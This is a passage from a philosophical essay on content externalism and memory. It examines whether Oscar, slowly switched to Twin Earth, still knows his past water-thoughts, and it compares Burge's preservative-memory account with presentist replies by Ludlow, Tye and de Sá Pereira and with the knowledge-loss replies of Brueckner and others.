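The recollection also does not verify itself in the way the judgement at t1 did. Burge later tried to explain what protects it instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his 2011 account of self-knowledge uses the idea of *brute error*, a mistake someone makes even though their faculties are working properly and they are using them properly. Perception allows brute errors, since a lighting engineer can fool a person with perfect eyesight. Burge argues that the self-knowledge over which people have special authority does not, and he appeals to preservative memory in explaining why.

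This is a strong claim to make about Oscar, because moving him to Twin Earth changed his surroundings without interfering with his brain. If Oscar wrongly judges at t2 that he used to think about twater, Burge must say that Oscar's memory failed, that Oscar misused it, or that the judgement was not of the authoritative kind.

Burge's reply also doesn't prove that Oscar knew at t1 what he was thinking. If Oscar's self-verifying judgement was not knowledge then, keeping it for several years would not turn it into knowledge. But the burden of proof was on Boghossian, who inferred Oscar's ignorance at t1 from his ignorance at t2. If Oscar is not ignorant at t2, the premise of that inference is false.

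### Conditions for preserving a thought

Burge's account implies three conditions for a recollection to have the content of an earlier thought. They can be stated for any system that has thoughts, whatever it consists of:

1. The system had a thought at an earlier time, and that thought had a definite content.
2. The earlier thought is among the causes of the system's present recollection.
3. The causal link works to retain the content. The recollection has its content because the earlier thought had it, and if the earlier thought had been a different one, the recollection would have differed in the same way.

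The second half of the last condition specifies what "retain" requires. If Oscar had grown up on Twin Earth, his recollection of a childhood thought should be about twater. A process that produced a thought about water regardless of what he had been thinking would not preserve the content of his earlier thought.

Each condition can fail while the others hold or seem to hold. A hypnotist might make Oscar seem to recall a thought that he never had, so there would be no earlier thought to preserve. Or Oscar might forget the thought completely and later guess it correctly by luck, in which case the thought at t1 would not have caused the guess.

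An earlier thought can cause a later one without passing on its content. Suppose Oscar wrote "The water was cold today" in his diary on Earth, and the diary travelled with him. At t2 he reads the entry and understands "water" as he now does when he talks to his neighbours. His earlier thought caused the sentence, and the sentence causes his present thought, but he takes the sentence to be about twater. If the entry instead revives his old memory of that day, the memory may preserve the content.

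Preservative memory in Burge's full sense must also keep what he calls the "attitude commitments" of the earlier thinking, so someone who only wondered whether water was wet should not later recall having believed it. It adds no new grounds, so the thinker must not infer the old thought from some present sign of it. The earlier thinking must also be the thinker's own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that a reasoner who relies on an earlier step without marking it as theirs would have to acquire the warrant for that step again.

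But the system does not have to know that it meets any of these conditions, be able to tell the old content from a look-alike, or still be in the surroundings where it had the thought. This is why Burge can say that Oscar remembers even though Oscar knows nothing about his journey.

Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, also defines memory by its causal connection with a past state, but requires only that the two contents be similar, which he explains in terms of entailment. This looser standard seems sensible for ordinary cases. Someone who thought that there was cold water in a blue glass may later recall only that there was water in a glass, which follows from the original thought. But the standard would not make a recollection about twater a memory of the old thought, because neither "there was water in the glass" nor "there was twater in the glass" entails the other.

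Bernecker denies that remembering something implies knowing it, so on his view a recollection could meet the three conditions without being knowledge. He also argues that nobody can tell by reflection alone whether they are remembering or only seem to be. If he is right, Oscar may remember his earlier thought perfectly but be unable to tell by reflection alone that he is remembering it.

### Gibbons on stored and inferred beliefs

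The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gibbons with those who think a memory's content depends partly on the surroundings at the time of recall, but Kraay groups him with Burge and says the two developed their accounts independently. Gibbons's own text supports Kraay's reading. He writes that a move to new surroundings by itself "does not change the content of what is stored in memory", and that the causal history of the stored state determines its content.

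His defence begins with present thoughts. When it consciously occurs to Oscar that there is water in front of him, this thought causes him to believe that he is having it. He usually doesn't notice this belief, because his attention is on the water. The belief inherits its content from the thought that caused it. Gibbons compares this with a man walking round his kitchen looking for water. The man's footsteps don't mean "water". He counts as looking for water because of the beliefs and desires that make him walk about, and he doesn't need to do anything else to make water the thing he is looking for.

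The belief about the thought then stays in memory. A year later, on Twin Earth, Oscar says, "Last year I thought that there was water in front of me." If he is expressing the belief he has had all along, it is still about water, and Gibbons counts it as knowledge. This fills the gap in the comparison with the proof, because Oscar's stored belief is already about his own thinking.

The sentence might instead come from an inference. People often know their date of birth and work out the season from it, so quickly that they may not notice any inference. Similarly, Oscar might look at the glass, think that there is twater in front of him, assume that he had the same thought last year, and say the same sentence. He would then be talking about twater, and what he said would be false. Oscar cannot tell by introspection whether he is drawing on a stored belief or on a quick inference. Gibbons accepts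 this and defends only the stored belief, on the ground that an inferred belief is never better than the evidence for it.

All this requires that Oscar can have two concepts that he uses in exactly the same way. To show this is possible, Gibbons imagines someone with two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family. They look alike, she has never seen them together, and she thinks they are one man. At dinner with her mother's relatives, she remembers a wedding and says, "Vinnie sure can dance." A week later, with her father's relatives, she remembers a party and says it again. Her two beliefs play the same part in her reasoning and may feel the same to her. But everything about the first conversation points to one cousin and everything about the second points to the other, so she has thought about two men without suspecting it.

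Other cases are less clear. Gibbons admits that if she believes that Vinnie is a lawyer on evidence from both cousins, there may be no fact about which cousin she has in mind. Some of Oscar's beliefs about "water" at t2 are presumably like this, since he has been adding to them for years on both planets. His recollection of a thought he had on a particular morning more plausibly has a definite content, because it comes from a single event.

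Gibbons concedes more than Burge does about what happens once someone tells Oscar about the switch. Until then, Oscar had treated everything he learned about either liquid as evidence about a single one. Now he distinguishes them and asks, "Last year, was I thinking about water or about twater?" Gibbons argues that both concepts in this question are new, since each rests on a distinction that Oscar did not make last year. The correct answer is therefore "neither". But Oscar has replaced his old concept with the two new ones, so he can no longer think his old thought, and he has lost his knowledge of it.

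It is strange that Oscar's memory should survive the move to another planet and then fail because someone told him about it. By Gibbons's own account, causal history determines the content of a stored belief, and the news does not change that history. Gibbons answers that history alone is not enough, because two concepts are the same only if they play a suitably similar part in the person's reasoning. He notes that not every discovery has this effect. A person who thinks that water never comes in bottles, and then sees some for sale, normally changes her mind about water and keeps the concept. Oscar's discovery is different because he now believes that there are two liquids. A follower of Burge could reply that Oscar gains the new concepts and keeps his memory of the old thought as it was.

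### Lawlor on thinking that refers back

In *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation*, Lawlor (2002) agrees with Burge that memory preserves content, but thinks he needs to specify a mechanism. Lawlor was responding to David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, who had argued against Burge that people reconstruct what they remember. If they do, every inference that takes time needs some support from experience after all.

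Lawlor's proposal takes its name from anaphora, the way a pronoun refers back to an earlier phrase. In "Oscar filled a glass and then dropped it", the word "it" refers to the glass because of its connection with the words "a glass". The speaker does not have to pick out the glass again, even if there are now other glasses on the table. Lawlor holds that a later thought can likewise take its content from an earlier one by referring back to it.

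This would explain why Oscar need not identify his old thought before recalling it, just as a person who uses "it" correctly does not first check which object the earlier phrase referred to. The comparison also suggests how Oscar could keep a content he cannot tell from its twin. If somebody secretly replaced the glass with an exact copy after he dropped it, "it" in his story would still refer to the first glass.

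Lawlor treats referring back to an earlier thought as a basic feature of how the mind works. Some philosophers hold that people think in an inner language with its own words and grammar, which might be expected to include pronouns, but Lawlor denies that there are inner pronouns. This avoids a difficulty, since an inner pronoun would itself need something to connect it with the right earlier thought. But treating the connection as basic leaves less to explain it with. If Oscar has had thousands of thoughts about water and twater, something has to settle which one he is referring back to. The likeliest candidate is the causal link in Burge's account, in which case talk of anaphora describes what the link does more than how it does it.

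She also concludes that the analogy between memory and testimony has limits. Burge had compared the two in *Content Preservation*, arguing that when people accept what others tell them, the communication can preserve a belief without adding to its justification. He also claimed that one person could acquire a priori knowledge from another in this way, but he has since withdrawn that claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2013 he considered it a large mistake, because a listener has to perceive the speaker's words, so the resulting knowledge always rests partly on experience.

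This retraction need not damage his account of memory. When the student uses step 2 of her proof, she doesn't perceive a message from her earlier self, so Burge's reason for changing his mind about testimony doesn't apply.

### Whether Oscar can still have the thought

Ludlow argued that an externalist is not entitled to appeal to preservative memory. Even if some mechanism could "freeze the contents of an initial mental episode" and carry them forward indefinitely, he says, externalism implies that Oscar's new surroundings determine the contents of his current thoughts. The mechanism would therefore preserve the content of a thought that Oscar can no longer have.

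Kraay replies that this begs the question. Burge thinks that a person's present surroundings determine the content of only some present thoughts, and that earlier surroundings determine the content of others through memory. Ludlow builds his own view of memory into his statement of externalism and then finds Burge's view inconsistent with it.

The original thought experiments do not favour Ludlow either. Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in their whole histories, so comparing them cannot show whether a person's thoughts depend on where he is now or on where he has been. Externalists generally agree that Oscar is still thinking about water on the first morning after the switch, although there is none on the planet. So someone can have a thought without being in the surroundings that gave it its content, and Ludlow needs to explain why several more years should make this impossible. He says that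 the earlier contents "must surely fade out of the picture" because Oscar now belongs to a new network of causes and speakers, but Oscar can join a new network without losing his connection with the old one.

That does not prove Burge right. Oscar's old concept might fade through disuse, or change so gradually under his new neighbours' influence that no one could say when it had gone. Kraay points out that Burge's description of memory is an empirical claim, and that Burge gives no scientific evidence for it. He says the same of Ludlow's claim about fading, and suspects that only scientific work could settle the matter. Burge has shown that an externalist can consistently believe in preservative memory, but not that people actually have it.

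Kraay also discusses Ludlow's later objection that Burge's view makes some apparently good inferences unsound because they mix old contents with new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2007 paper by Laura Schroeter on a different issue with the cases in which Burge rejects premise (3).

### When the present prompts the memory

Suppose Oscar is filling a glass at t2 when he remembers his kitchen on Earth. The twater running from the tap helps cause his recollection. If causes determine content, why doesn't the twater influence what he recalls?

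Burge needs the ordinary distinction between what triggers a recollection and what the recollection is about. The smell of floor polish in a hotel may remind a woman of her old school, but she is then thinking about the school, not the hotel. The smell affects which memory comes to mind but doesn't give the memory its content. In terms of the three conditions, the earlier thought must be the cause that accounts for the content, though other causes may decide when the recollection occurs.

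The distinction is harder to apply when Oscar uses the thing in front of him to say what he remembers. If he points at the glass and says, "Even as a boy I thought this stuff was tasteless", he is talking about twater, which he never encountered as a boy. What he says is false even if his memory is working perfectly. In a less obvious case from Gibbons, Oscar notices a purplish glint in some twater and says, "I was wrong last year to think that water never has a purplish glint." He may be expressing a stored belief about what he thought last year. That belief is about water, and it is true. Or he may have assumed that this is the same liquid and inferred that he used to have a belief about it, in which case he is wrong about what he thought. Gibbons says that if Oscar draws on both memory and what he sees, both contribute to the content.

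Oscar may not know what he used to think even when he recalls it correctly, because he could so easily have inferred it instead and got it wrong. An example that Gibbons uses for present thoughts helps here. You see a duck on a pond where there are also some decoys. If the decoys are lifelike enough to fool you, you don't know that you are looking at a duck. If they are so crude that you would have recognised one as a decoy, you do know, even if you never thought about decoys. Whether you know depends on what you would have believed if things had been slightly different.

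Oscar's judgements about his present thoughts pass this test, as Falvey and Owens had pointed out. So does a stored belief about a past thought, because if he had been thinking about twater last year, he would have stored the belief that he was thinking about twater. But he might easily have relied on the glass in front of him instead of his memory. He would then have used the same words, and it would have seemed to him that he was remembering, but he would have been wrong.

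The answer depends on how broadly we describe Oscar's method. If he is retrieving a stored belief, his method is reliable, and Gibbons's distinction between storage and inference supports this description. If he is reporting whatever seems to him to be a memory, his method is much less reliable on Twin Earth than it was on Earth. A critic can insist on the broader description because Oscar cannot tell the two processes apart. Burge and Gibbons can answer that people's knowledge generally depends on how they came by their beliefs, whether or not they can tell how.

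The cases in which Oscar is wrong about his earlier thought do little to support Boghossian's argument. Boghossian asked what could explain Oscar's ignorance at t2 if Oscar had once known and had not forgotten. A mistaken inference from the glass would explain it without giving any reason to think that Oscar was ignorant at t1. But the more often people reconstruct their past thoughts from their surroundings, the fewer recollections Burge's reply covers. Richardson complains in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that both Boghossian's argument and the replies to it overlook scientific findings about memory.

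## The rival view: recollection takes its content from present surroundings

On Burge's account, Oscar's later recollection takes its content from the thought he had on Earth. Peter Ludlow, Michael Tye and, for a time, Sven Bernecker held instead that a recollection takes its content from the surroundings in which it occurs. When Oscar looks back from Twin Earth and says "I was thinking that water is wet", his word "water" would then mean twater, as it does in everything else he says there. Bernecker calls this the presentist view of memory and calls views like Burge's pastist.

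### Why present surroundings might matter

A recollection happens in the present, even though it concerns the past. At t2, Oscar recalls his kitchen while on Twin Earth, and Ludlow saw no reason to treat this thought differently from Oscar's other thoughts there. In a 1995 passage that Kraay quotes, Ludlow says an externalist must accept that "the content of a memory is fixed at the time recollection takes place". He reasons that current surroundings determine the content of a switched thinker's thoughts, and recollections have content, so current surroundings determine the content of recollections too.

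Burge would reject the first step, because he exempts recollections. Ludlow therefore needs a reason to include them, and Tye offered two in 1998.

One argument for this view concerns deference. Burge's arthritis patient means by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it, because he is willing to let them correct him. Oscar treats "water" in the same way. If a neighbour asks him at t2 what he means when he says that he drank water as a boy, he will point to the tap or send her to a chemist, who will say that "water" refers to twater. In *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, de Sá Pereira (2016) adds that no expert on the planet would answer "water or twater". He doubts that Burge can combine preservative memory with Burge's own view that people defer to the experts around them.

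But when Oscar points to the tap, he may only be showing what he believes he drank, since he thinks there has only ever been one liquid. The woman who mistakes her two cousins for one man would readily point to the wrong cousin if asked who had danced at the wedding, but she could still be remembering the right one. De Sá Pereira admits that Tye's argument won't persuade anyone who already thinks that a move doesn't change stored contents.

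Tye also supports the view with an example. Suppose Oscar says at t2 that he drinks nothing but water these days, though long ago he used to drink water with gin in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye argues that Oscar is comparing his present habits with his past ones, and that the comparison requires both uses of "water" to refer to the same liquid. The first plainly refers to twater, so the second must too, although it expresses a memory from Earth.

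This is the presentist view's best intuitive support, because it is hard to believe that a man changes the subject halfway through a sentence without noticing. But Oscar's intention to compare one liquid with itself does not ensure that he succeeds. Heal (1998), replying to Tye, thought that such a man has confused two kinds of liquid, not that his memories have changed their content. If Tye is right about the sentence, its second half is false, because Oscar never mixed gin with twater on Earth.

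### A loss without a fault

Presentists can answer Boghossian directly. He asked why Oscar should fail to know at t2 what he was thinking at t1, unless he had forgotten or had never known. A presentist can say that Oscar did know, and that he lost the knowledge by moving to Twin Earth, though nothing went wrong in his brain. Similarly, a watch that keeps perfect time shows the wrong hour after its owner flies to Tokyo. Oscar's memory works as it always did, but on Twin Earth it produces a thought about twater, so his failure to know at t2 does not show that he was ignorant at t1.

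Ludlow presented his answer as a denial of premise (1), that if Oscar forgets nothing, then he knows at t2 what he knew at t1. He wrote that premise (3), that Oscar does not know the old thought at t2, was the natural one to attack, but that most attacks on it had failed. However, he also claimed that Oscar's recollections on Twin Earth are a reliable source of knowledge about his past. Brueckner objected that the false premise would then be (3).

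To deny premise (1), Ludlow has to say both that Oscar has lost the knowledge and that he has forgotten nothing. Brueckner would not accept the second claim, because he counted this kind of loss as forgetting. In Kraay's view, Ludlow had an argument against premise (1) only in 1999, after he accepted that Oscar's recollections on Twin Earth are false.

### Reports that come out false

He accepted this in response to an objection that Frank Hofmann had raised in a 1995 manuscript. Hofmann imagined a traveller called Peter who has tasted arugula and later moves, without knowing it, to a place where people use the name for a different leaf, "tarugula". On the presentist view, Peter now recalls having tasted tarugula, though it was arugula that he tasted. Hofmann says that memory is supposed to recall the very thoughts a person once had, and that on this view it "turns into an empty, absurd faculty".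 Brueckner made the same objection in 1997. If Oscar's report at t2 means "I was thinking that twater is wet", it is false, because he was thinking about water.

Ludlow first answered that no memory changes from true to false. Since memories with different contents are different memories, Oscar has one memory about water on Earth and another about twater on Twin Earth, and each can be reliable where it occurs. Oscar might learn on Earth that water is wet and years later, on Twin Earth, recall that twater is wet. Ludlow found it hard to see why the later recollection should be any less reliable than one from before he moved.

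Kraay notices that this example is about a liquid, whereas Boghossian's argument is about a thought. He rewrites it so that Oscar is reporting on himself:

- At the time: "I am thinking that water is wet."
- Later, still on Earth: "I recall that I was thinking that water is wet."
- On Twin Earth: "I recall that I was thinking that twater is wet."

The last report is false even though twater is wet, because Oscar was not thinking about twater. Having two memories instead of one does not help if the second is wrong. Kraay adds that Hofmann never supposed there was only one memory.

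Ludlow then argued that the purpose of memory is "to provide information about past episodes relative to current environmental conditions". Bernecker agreed in 1998, and said that carrying the old content forward might be enough for remembering but was not necessary. If they are right, Hofmann's complaint that memory no longer repeats old thoughts begs the question, because it assumes that memory should repeat them, which they deny.

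People can truthfully describe the past in present terms when those terms refer to the things they are describing. A woman who grew up in Ceylon can say that she remembers her childhood in Sri Lanka, because both names refer to the same island. Oscar cannot describe his past this way, because on the presentist view his present word refers to a different liquid from the one he used to drink.

Kraay calls the proposal "utterly implausible" for roughly this reason. He thinks Ludlow and Bernecker concede that a thought about twater is not a memory *of* water, but hope it might still be a memory *about* the earlier episode. Neither explains what "about" means here. Just as a book about water is not a book about twater, a recollection cannot be about water if its concept is of twater and its subject matter is twater. Oscar also learns nothing about how his old surroundings differed from his new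 ones, since they seem exactly alike to him.

### False but useful

By 1999 Ludlow was saying that memories ought to give us information about past episodes that is *relevant* to current conditions, where he had earlier written *relative*. Kraay considers the difference crucial, because a belief can be useful in present conditions without being true. Ludlow conceded that if Oscar fell into a lake on Earth, his belief at t2 that he fell into twater "is literally false". But he argued that the memory still helps Oscar. If Oscar believed on Earth that people can drown in water, he will believe on Twin Earth that they can drown in twater, and he will be right to stay out of the lake there.

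The presentist view does well with Oscar's general beliefs, which usually remain true after the switch because twater behaves like water in every way he has noticed, but it does badly with his beliefs about his own past, which do not remain true.

| What Oscar says at t2 | On the presentist view | On the pastist view |
|---|---|---|
| "People can drown in water", which he learned on Earth | True, and about twater | True, and about water |
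| "I fell into water", about a day on Earth | False, because the lake held no twater | True |
| "I was thinking that water is wet", about a morning on Earth | False, because he was not thinking about twater | True |

The last row is the one that matters to Boghossian's argument.

Usefulness doesn't favour the presentist view, even in the first row. On Burge's account, Oscar recalls that people can drown in water, takes the lake to be full of water, and stays out of it. He is wrong about what is in the lake, but he is as safe as he would be on the presentist view. In the 1990s Ludlow and Bernecker also argued that memory has survival value because it modifies old information to suit an organism's present surroundings. De Sá Pereira is on their side but rejects this argument. He points out that a matriarch elephant has to remember in a drought where she once found H2O, and that the herd might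 die if her memory came to be about something else. He concludes that supporters of either view could appeal to evolution.

Ludlow also hinted that Oscar's loss is only partial. Thoughts about water and twater may be alike in what depends on the thinker alone, such as their role in his reasoning, and Oscar's memory retains that much. Kraay answers that this is another way of saying the false belief is useful.

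Kraay accepts that this 1999 version answers premise (1), but he objects that it makes every thought that involved a lost concept impossible to remember. That consequence doesn't save Boghossian's inference that Oscar never knew, which fails if Oscar knew and then lost the knowledge, however much else he lost with it. Kraay also exaggerates when he says that the earlier version makes *every* recollection false in cases of slow switching. The belief about drowning is still true, and so is any memory that does not involve a switched concept, such as Oscar's memory of having had a headache on Tuesday.

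Presentism has a worse consequence for Ludlow than for most presentists, because he thinks that people go through slow switches all the time. Consider an American who has lived in London long enough to mean by "chicory" what Londoners mean. On Ludlow's view, if she says that she hated chicory as a child, she is wrong, because the leaf she hated is the one she would now call endive. Ordinary people must then often say false things like this about their own past and never find out.

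### Memories whose content changes

In a 1999 book, Ludlow also tried to make Oscar's reports true by suggesting that a thought might have different contents at different times. Oscar's thought at t1 was about water while he lived on Earth, but considered from t2, the same thought is about twater. If so, Oscar speaks truly when he says at t2 that he was thinking that twater is wet. Ludlow argued that Boghossian had tacitly assumed that a thought with a certain content at t1 still has that content at t2.

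Kraay objects that Ludlow confuses sentences with thoughts. Externalists agree that the sentence "Water is wet" can express one thought on Earth and another on Twin Earth, but they deny that a single thought can change from one content to the other.

The proposal also has an odd consequence for thoughts that were true. At t1 Oscar pointed at a glass and thought "That's water", and he was right. If this thought is now about twater, it seems to have become false, because there was no twater in the glass. Whether Oscar was right at t1 would then depend on where he later lived. De Sá Pereira calls it "an Orwellian absurdity" to suppose that later events could determine whether past thoughts were true. He holds only that they can affect the truth of what a person now *recalls* about those thoughts.

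According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ludlow replaced his earlier view in 2004 with one on which a memory is an object extended in time, with stages that have different contents. Just as one man can be short at five and tall at twenty, one memory can have a stage about water and a later stage about twater. Ludlow could then say that Oscar has kept his memory throughout and in that sense has forgotten nothing. But the later stage represents Oscar as having thought about twater at t1, which is still false unless the content of the original thought has changed too. Burge had already criticised a view of this kind in 1998.

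### The traveller who reasons from memory

De Sá Pereira does not try to make the switched thinker's recollections true. He argues that externalists *need* them to be false, and his main example comes from a second argument of Boghossian's, published in 1992. Suppose a traveller once learned on Earth that Pavarotti had swum in Lake Taupo. After years on Twin Earth, he goes to a concert by Pavarotti's double. The next day he reasons as follows:

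1. The singer I heard yesterday was Pavarotti.
2. Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
3. So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The conclusion is false, because the double never swam there. If memory keeps its old content, both premises are true, since the first is about the double and the second is about the original Pavarotti. The reasoning is then invalid because the name changes its reference between the premises, and the traveller could not discover this without empirical investigation. Boghossian concluded that externalism conflicts with the idea that people can tell by reflection alone whether they are reasoning well.

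On the presentist view, "Pavarotti" refers to the double throughout the traveller's argument. His reasoning is valid, but his conclusion is false because premise 2 is false. He is mistaken about who swam in the lake, as he might have been if the swimmer had been Plácido Domingo. De Sá Pereira thinks this explains the case better, because it attributes no logical error to the traveller.

He has a point, since people often start from a false premise, but an equivocation that no amount of care could detect is disturbing. Still, the argument is also bad on the presentist view. Ludlow used a similar example against Burge in 1999. Oscar says that he is thinking that water is wet, that he thought so at t1, and that he has therefore thought it at least twice. Ludlow complained that preservative memory makes this argument unsound, but it is also unsound on the presentist view, because Oscar did not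 think at t1 that twater is wet.

Kraay sees nothing special in such failures. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus may say he saw one this morning and the other tonight, and so has seen two stars. His argument looks sound to him, but he is wrong. Burge says that anyone who reasons like the traveller or Oscar has misidentified something in memory, not reasoned badly. On that account, the traveller correctly remembers who swam in the lake but mistakes last night's singer for him. For someone who wants to know about the past, this seems a better error to make than the one in de Sá Pereira's account, because the original memory remains true.

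De Sá Pereira also appeals to a principle from David Kaplan's work on words such as "I" and "now", that we should evaluate all the lines of an argument in the same context. If I reason at two o'clock that it is raining now and so I should stay in, my argument is not undermined because the rain has stopped by six. De Sá Pereira infers that we should interpret every line of the traveller's argument by his situation on Twin Earth, where "Pavarotti" refers to the double.

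The principle does not support so strong a conclusion. Someone can use the word "bank" twice in one conversation, for a riverside and for a place that keeps money, without changing the context. If the traveller has two concepts that he expresses with one name, he can likewise use both in a single argument. De Sá Pereira says all sides agree that the name in the memory premise changes its reference after a switch, but a pastist denies this.

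His remaining argument is that surroundings can cause people to misremember as well as to forget, and he gives an example from his own life. As a boy he believed, like most people in his native Brazil, that an "ounce" was a single species of big cat. He once followed the footprints of a "brown ounce", which was a puma. Years later, after learning at college that jaguars and pumas are separate species, he pointed to a jaguar in a zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal, except that it had been entirely brown. He says he had lost no information but misremembered a puma as a jaguar because he now lived among people who distinguish the two.

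This case is a good example of an honest mistake about the past, but a pastist can explain it too. De Sá Pereira remembered the footprints and the brown cat correctly, but then wrongly identified the cat with the animal he was pointing at. Gibbons would say that what he told his son came partly from memory and partly from what he saw in front of him. To support the presentist view, the example would have to show that the stored memory itself was now about jaguars, but his remark that the animal was brown suggests it was not.

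### Why Bernecker changed sides

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the presentist view has lost support in recent years, and Bernecker gave it up. In *Memory and externalism* (2004), he holds that the content of memories depends on the person's *past* surroundings. In 1998 he had rejected the requirement that a recollection at least resemble the earlier thought in content, but the theory he summarises in *Précis of memory* (2010) includes it.

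His main reason, which de Sá Pereira quotes, is that the presentist view leads to "an absurd conception of memory", because the truth of memories would depend on present states of affairs instead of past ones. He makes the same objection to futurist views, on which surroundings the person has yet to encounter also help determine what a memory is about. De Sá Pereira replies that memory can fail for many reasons, and that a change of surroundings may be one of them. This is fair, but on the presentist view Oscar gets it wrong every time he tries to recall a thought about water.

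De Sá Pereira attributes a further reason to Bernecker, that remembering seems to depend on what is inside the head and not on where a person lives. But Bernecker probably meant to report other people's doubts. He says that the conclusion "strikes some as implausible", but he himself believes that a change of surroundings can cause memory to fail, and he dismisses doubts about this on the same page.

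The Encyclopedia describes Bernecker's later position as close to Burge's, but according to de Sá Pereira, Bernecker still thinks that Oscar's new concept replaces his old one. The memory Oscar stored on Earth never becomes a memory about twater, but after the switch he no longer has the concept he needs to recall it. For Bernecker, a change of surroundings can deprive people of a memory but cannot give it a new content. He can still reply to Boghossian, as the presentists did, that Oscar lost his knowledge although nothing went wrong in his brain, and he does not have to count a false report about twater as a memory.

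## Replies that the thinker knew and then lost the knowledge

Boghossian held that if Oscar is ignorant at t2, he has either forgotten what he was thinking on Earth or never knew it. Burge denies that Oscar is ignorant. Other externalists accept the ignorance but say that Oscar knew at t1 and has since lost the knowledge. They can say this without adopting the presentist view of memory. They disagree about how he lost the knowledge. Some hold that the move made him forget, so premise (2) is false. Others hold that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, so premise (1) is false.

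### Whether losing a concept is forgetting

Brueckner (1997), in *Externalism and memory*, defends both positions at different points. He first argues that the thinker forgets, assuming that a new concept replaces the old one. Suppose a man thinks at t1 that chicory is bitter. Someone then moves him to a place where "chicory" means another leaf, twicory, and he stays there until he has lost his old concept. When he tries to recall the thought, he applies the wrong concept because he no longer has the right one. Brueckner argues that if the man once knew what he was thinking and now gets it wrong, he has forgotten something, and that Boghossian had no right to stipulate otherwise.

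In an endnote, Brueckner wonders whether forgetting is narrower than failing to remember. He suggests that a person who has forgotten something cannot "confidently and correctly answer" questions about it. For example, a woman who doesn't remember a childhood holiday might be able to answer questions about it only because a friend has told her all about it. On Brueckner's suggestion, she still doesn't remember the holiday, but she no longer counts as having forgotten it. Kraay finds this implausible. If the friend revived her memory, she had forgotten the holiday and then remembered it. If not, her ability to repeat the friend's story hardly shows that she hasn't forgotten it.

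A real case makes the suggestion seem more plausible. In *Further thoughts on memory*, Bernecker (2011) discusses a man, R.B., who injured his head in a car accident. R.B. could say where he had lived and who his friends were, but none of it felt like his own past. He compared it to knowing about the Civil War. Over about eight months, the sense that these memories were his returned, at first one memory at a time. R.B. passed Brueckner's test for not having forgotten, although something had plainly gone wrong with his memory. Oscar would fail the test because, under concept replacement, he confidently gives the wrong answer when asked what he was thinking at t1.

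Kraay argues that forgetting is only one kind of memory failure. If a botched lobotomy destroys much of what a patient knew, we would not say that she has merely forgotten it. We also tend to blame people for what they forget, but excuse them when something beyond their control damages their memory. Kraay thinks that losing a concept is like the patient's loss, and so that Brueckner's objection to premise (2) fails.

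Blame is a poor guide to whether someone has forgotten something. We readily say that people with dementia forget their grandchildren's names, though nobody blames them for it. Even if Kraay is right about the word "forget", this does little to help Boghossian, because Oscar will then have lost his knowledge without forgetting anything, which makes premise (1) false. Kraay sees that Brueckner could recast his argument in this way, and objects only that Oscar would still be unable to remember.

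Such losses also have real examples, not just ones involving imaginary planets. Faria's *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability* (2021) describes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's interviews with Otto Stern and Niels Bohr, two of the physicists who made the quantum revolution. Kuhn found that they could not make sense of some of their own earlier work, because they read it in terms of the theory that had come out of it. It would be odd to conclude that they had not known what they were thinking when they did the work. Faria holds that people can lose access to a thought in this way "through no forgetting". Kuhn spoke of distortions of memory, so his interviews don't settle what to call the loss, but they make it easier to believe that a change of concepts can cause one.

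### Tracing the argument under each sense

Nagasawa (2002), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, contends that Boghossian's argument equivocates on "forgetting". We can test this charge by separating two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, people forget when their memory itself goes wrong, as when a memory fades. In the broad sense, they forget anything they once knew and can no longer remember, whatever the reason.

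N stands for "S forgets nothing in the narrow sense" and B for "S forgets nothing in the broad sense". As before, K1 is the claim that S knows at t1 what S is thinking at t1, and K2 is the claim that S knows at t2 what S was thinking at t1. Premise (3), that K2 is false, stays the same throughout.

| Sense in premise (1) | Sense in premise (2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: N → (K1 → K2) | Narrow: N | Valid, but premise (1) is false if a change of concepts can remove knowledge |
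| Broad: B → (K1 → K2) | Broad: B | Valid, but premise (2) is false if Oscar knew at t1 |
| Broad: B → (K1 → K2) | Narrow: N | Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow |

The last row mixes the two senses, much as Boghossian does when he moves from "remembers everything" to "has forgotten". Its conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that N and K1 are true and that B and K2 are false. Oscar's memory works properly and he knew his thought at t1, but he cannot remember it at t2. Premise (1) is true because B is false, premise (2) is true because N is true, and premise (3) is true because K2 is false. But K1 is true, so the conclusion that K1 is false is wrong.

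Boghossian could repair the argument by adding the premise that people whose memory works properly can still remember everything they knew. But an externalist who believes in concept replacement will deny that premise.

Fernández (2016), in *Externalism, self-knowledge and memory*, similarly concedes that, if externalism is true, there is a sense in which memory does not give people access to the contents of their past thoughts. But he argues that losing access in this sense cannot support Boghossian's conclusion. He draws on two-dimensional semantics, a family of theories on which a thought has a second content besides the one that depends on surroundings. This second content works like a rule that on Earth yields a thought about water and on Twin Earth yields a thought about twater. On such a theory, Oscar could remember the rule even if he could no longer tell what it yielded at t1. An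 opponent might then ask whether, at t1, Oscar had access to anything more than the rule.

### Fake barns

Brueckner's other reply is that Oscar might remember his old thought and still not know what it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a standard example from the theory of knowledge to explain how someone can lose knowledge without any failure of memory. At two o'clock, a driver passes a barn in ordinary farmland and knows there is a barn nearby. By three she has entered a district full of fake barns, painted fronts with nothing behind them. She still believes there is a barn nearby, and there happens to be one. But she no longer knows it, because she would believe the same thing if all the barns around her were fakes.

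The example needs adjusting to fit premise (1). "Nearby" refers to one place at two o'clock and another at three, so there is strictly no one proposition that the driver knew and then stopped knowing. If we ask instead whether she still knows that there was a barn beside the road at two o'clock, the fakes don't seem to threaten her knowledge, since none of them stood there.

Suppose, though, that by four o'clock she has passed forty fakes and taken each for a barn. She now accurately recalls the real barn, which had a red door and which she saw early in the journey. But she might easily have been recalling a fake and noticed no difference, so it is doubtful that she still knows she saw a barn. Oscar is in a similar position at t2, because for years he has been storing thoughts about twater that he would express with the word "water". Even when he correctly recalls a thought about water, he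 might easily have ascribed a twater thought to himself instead.

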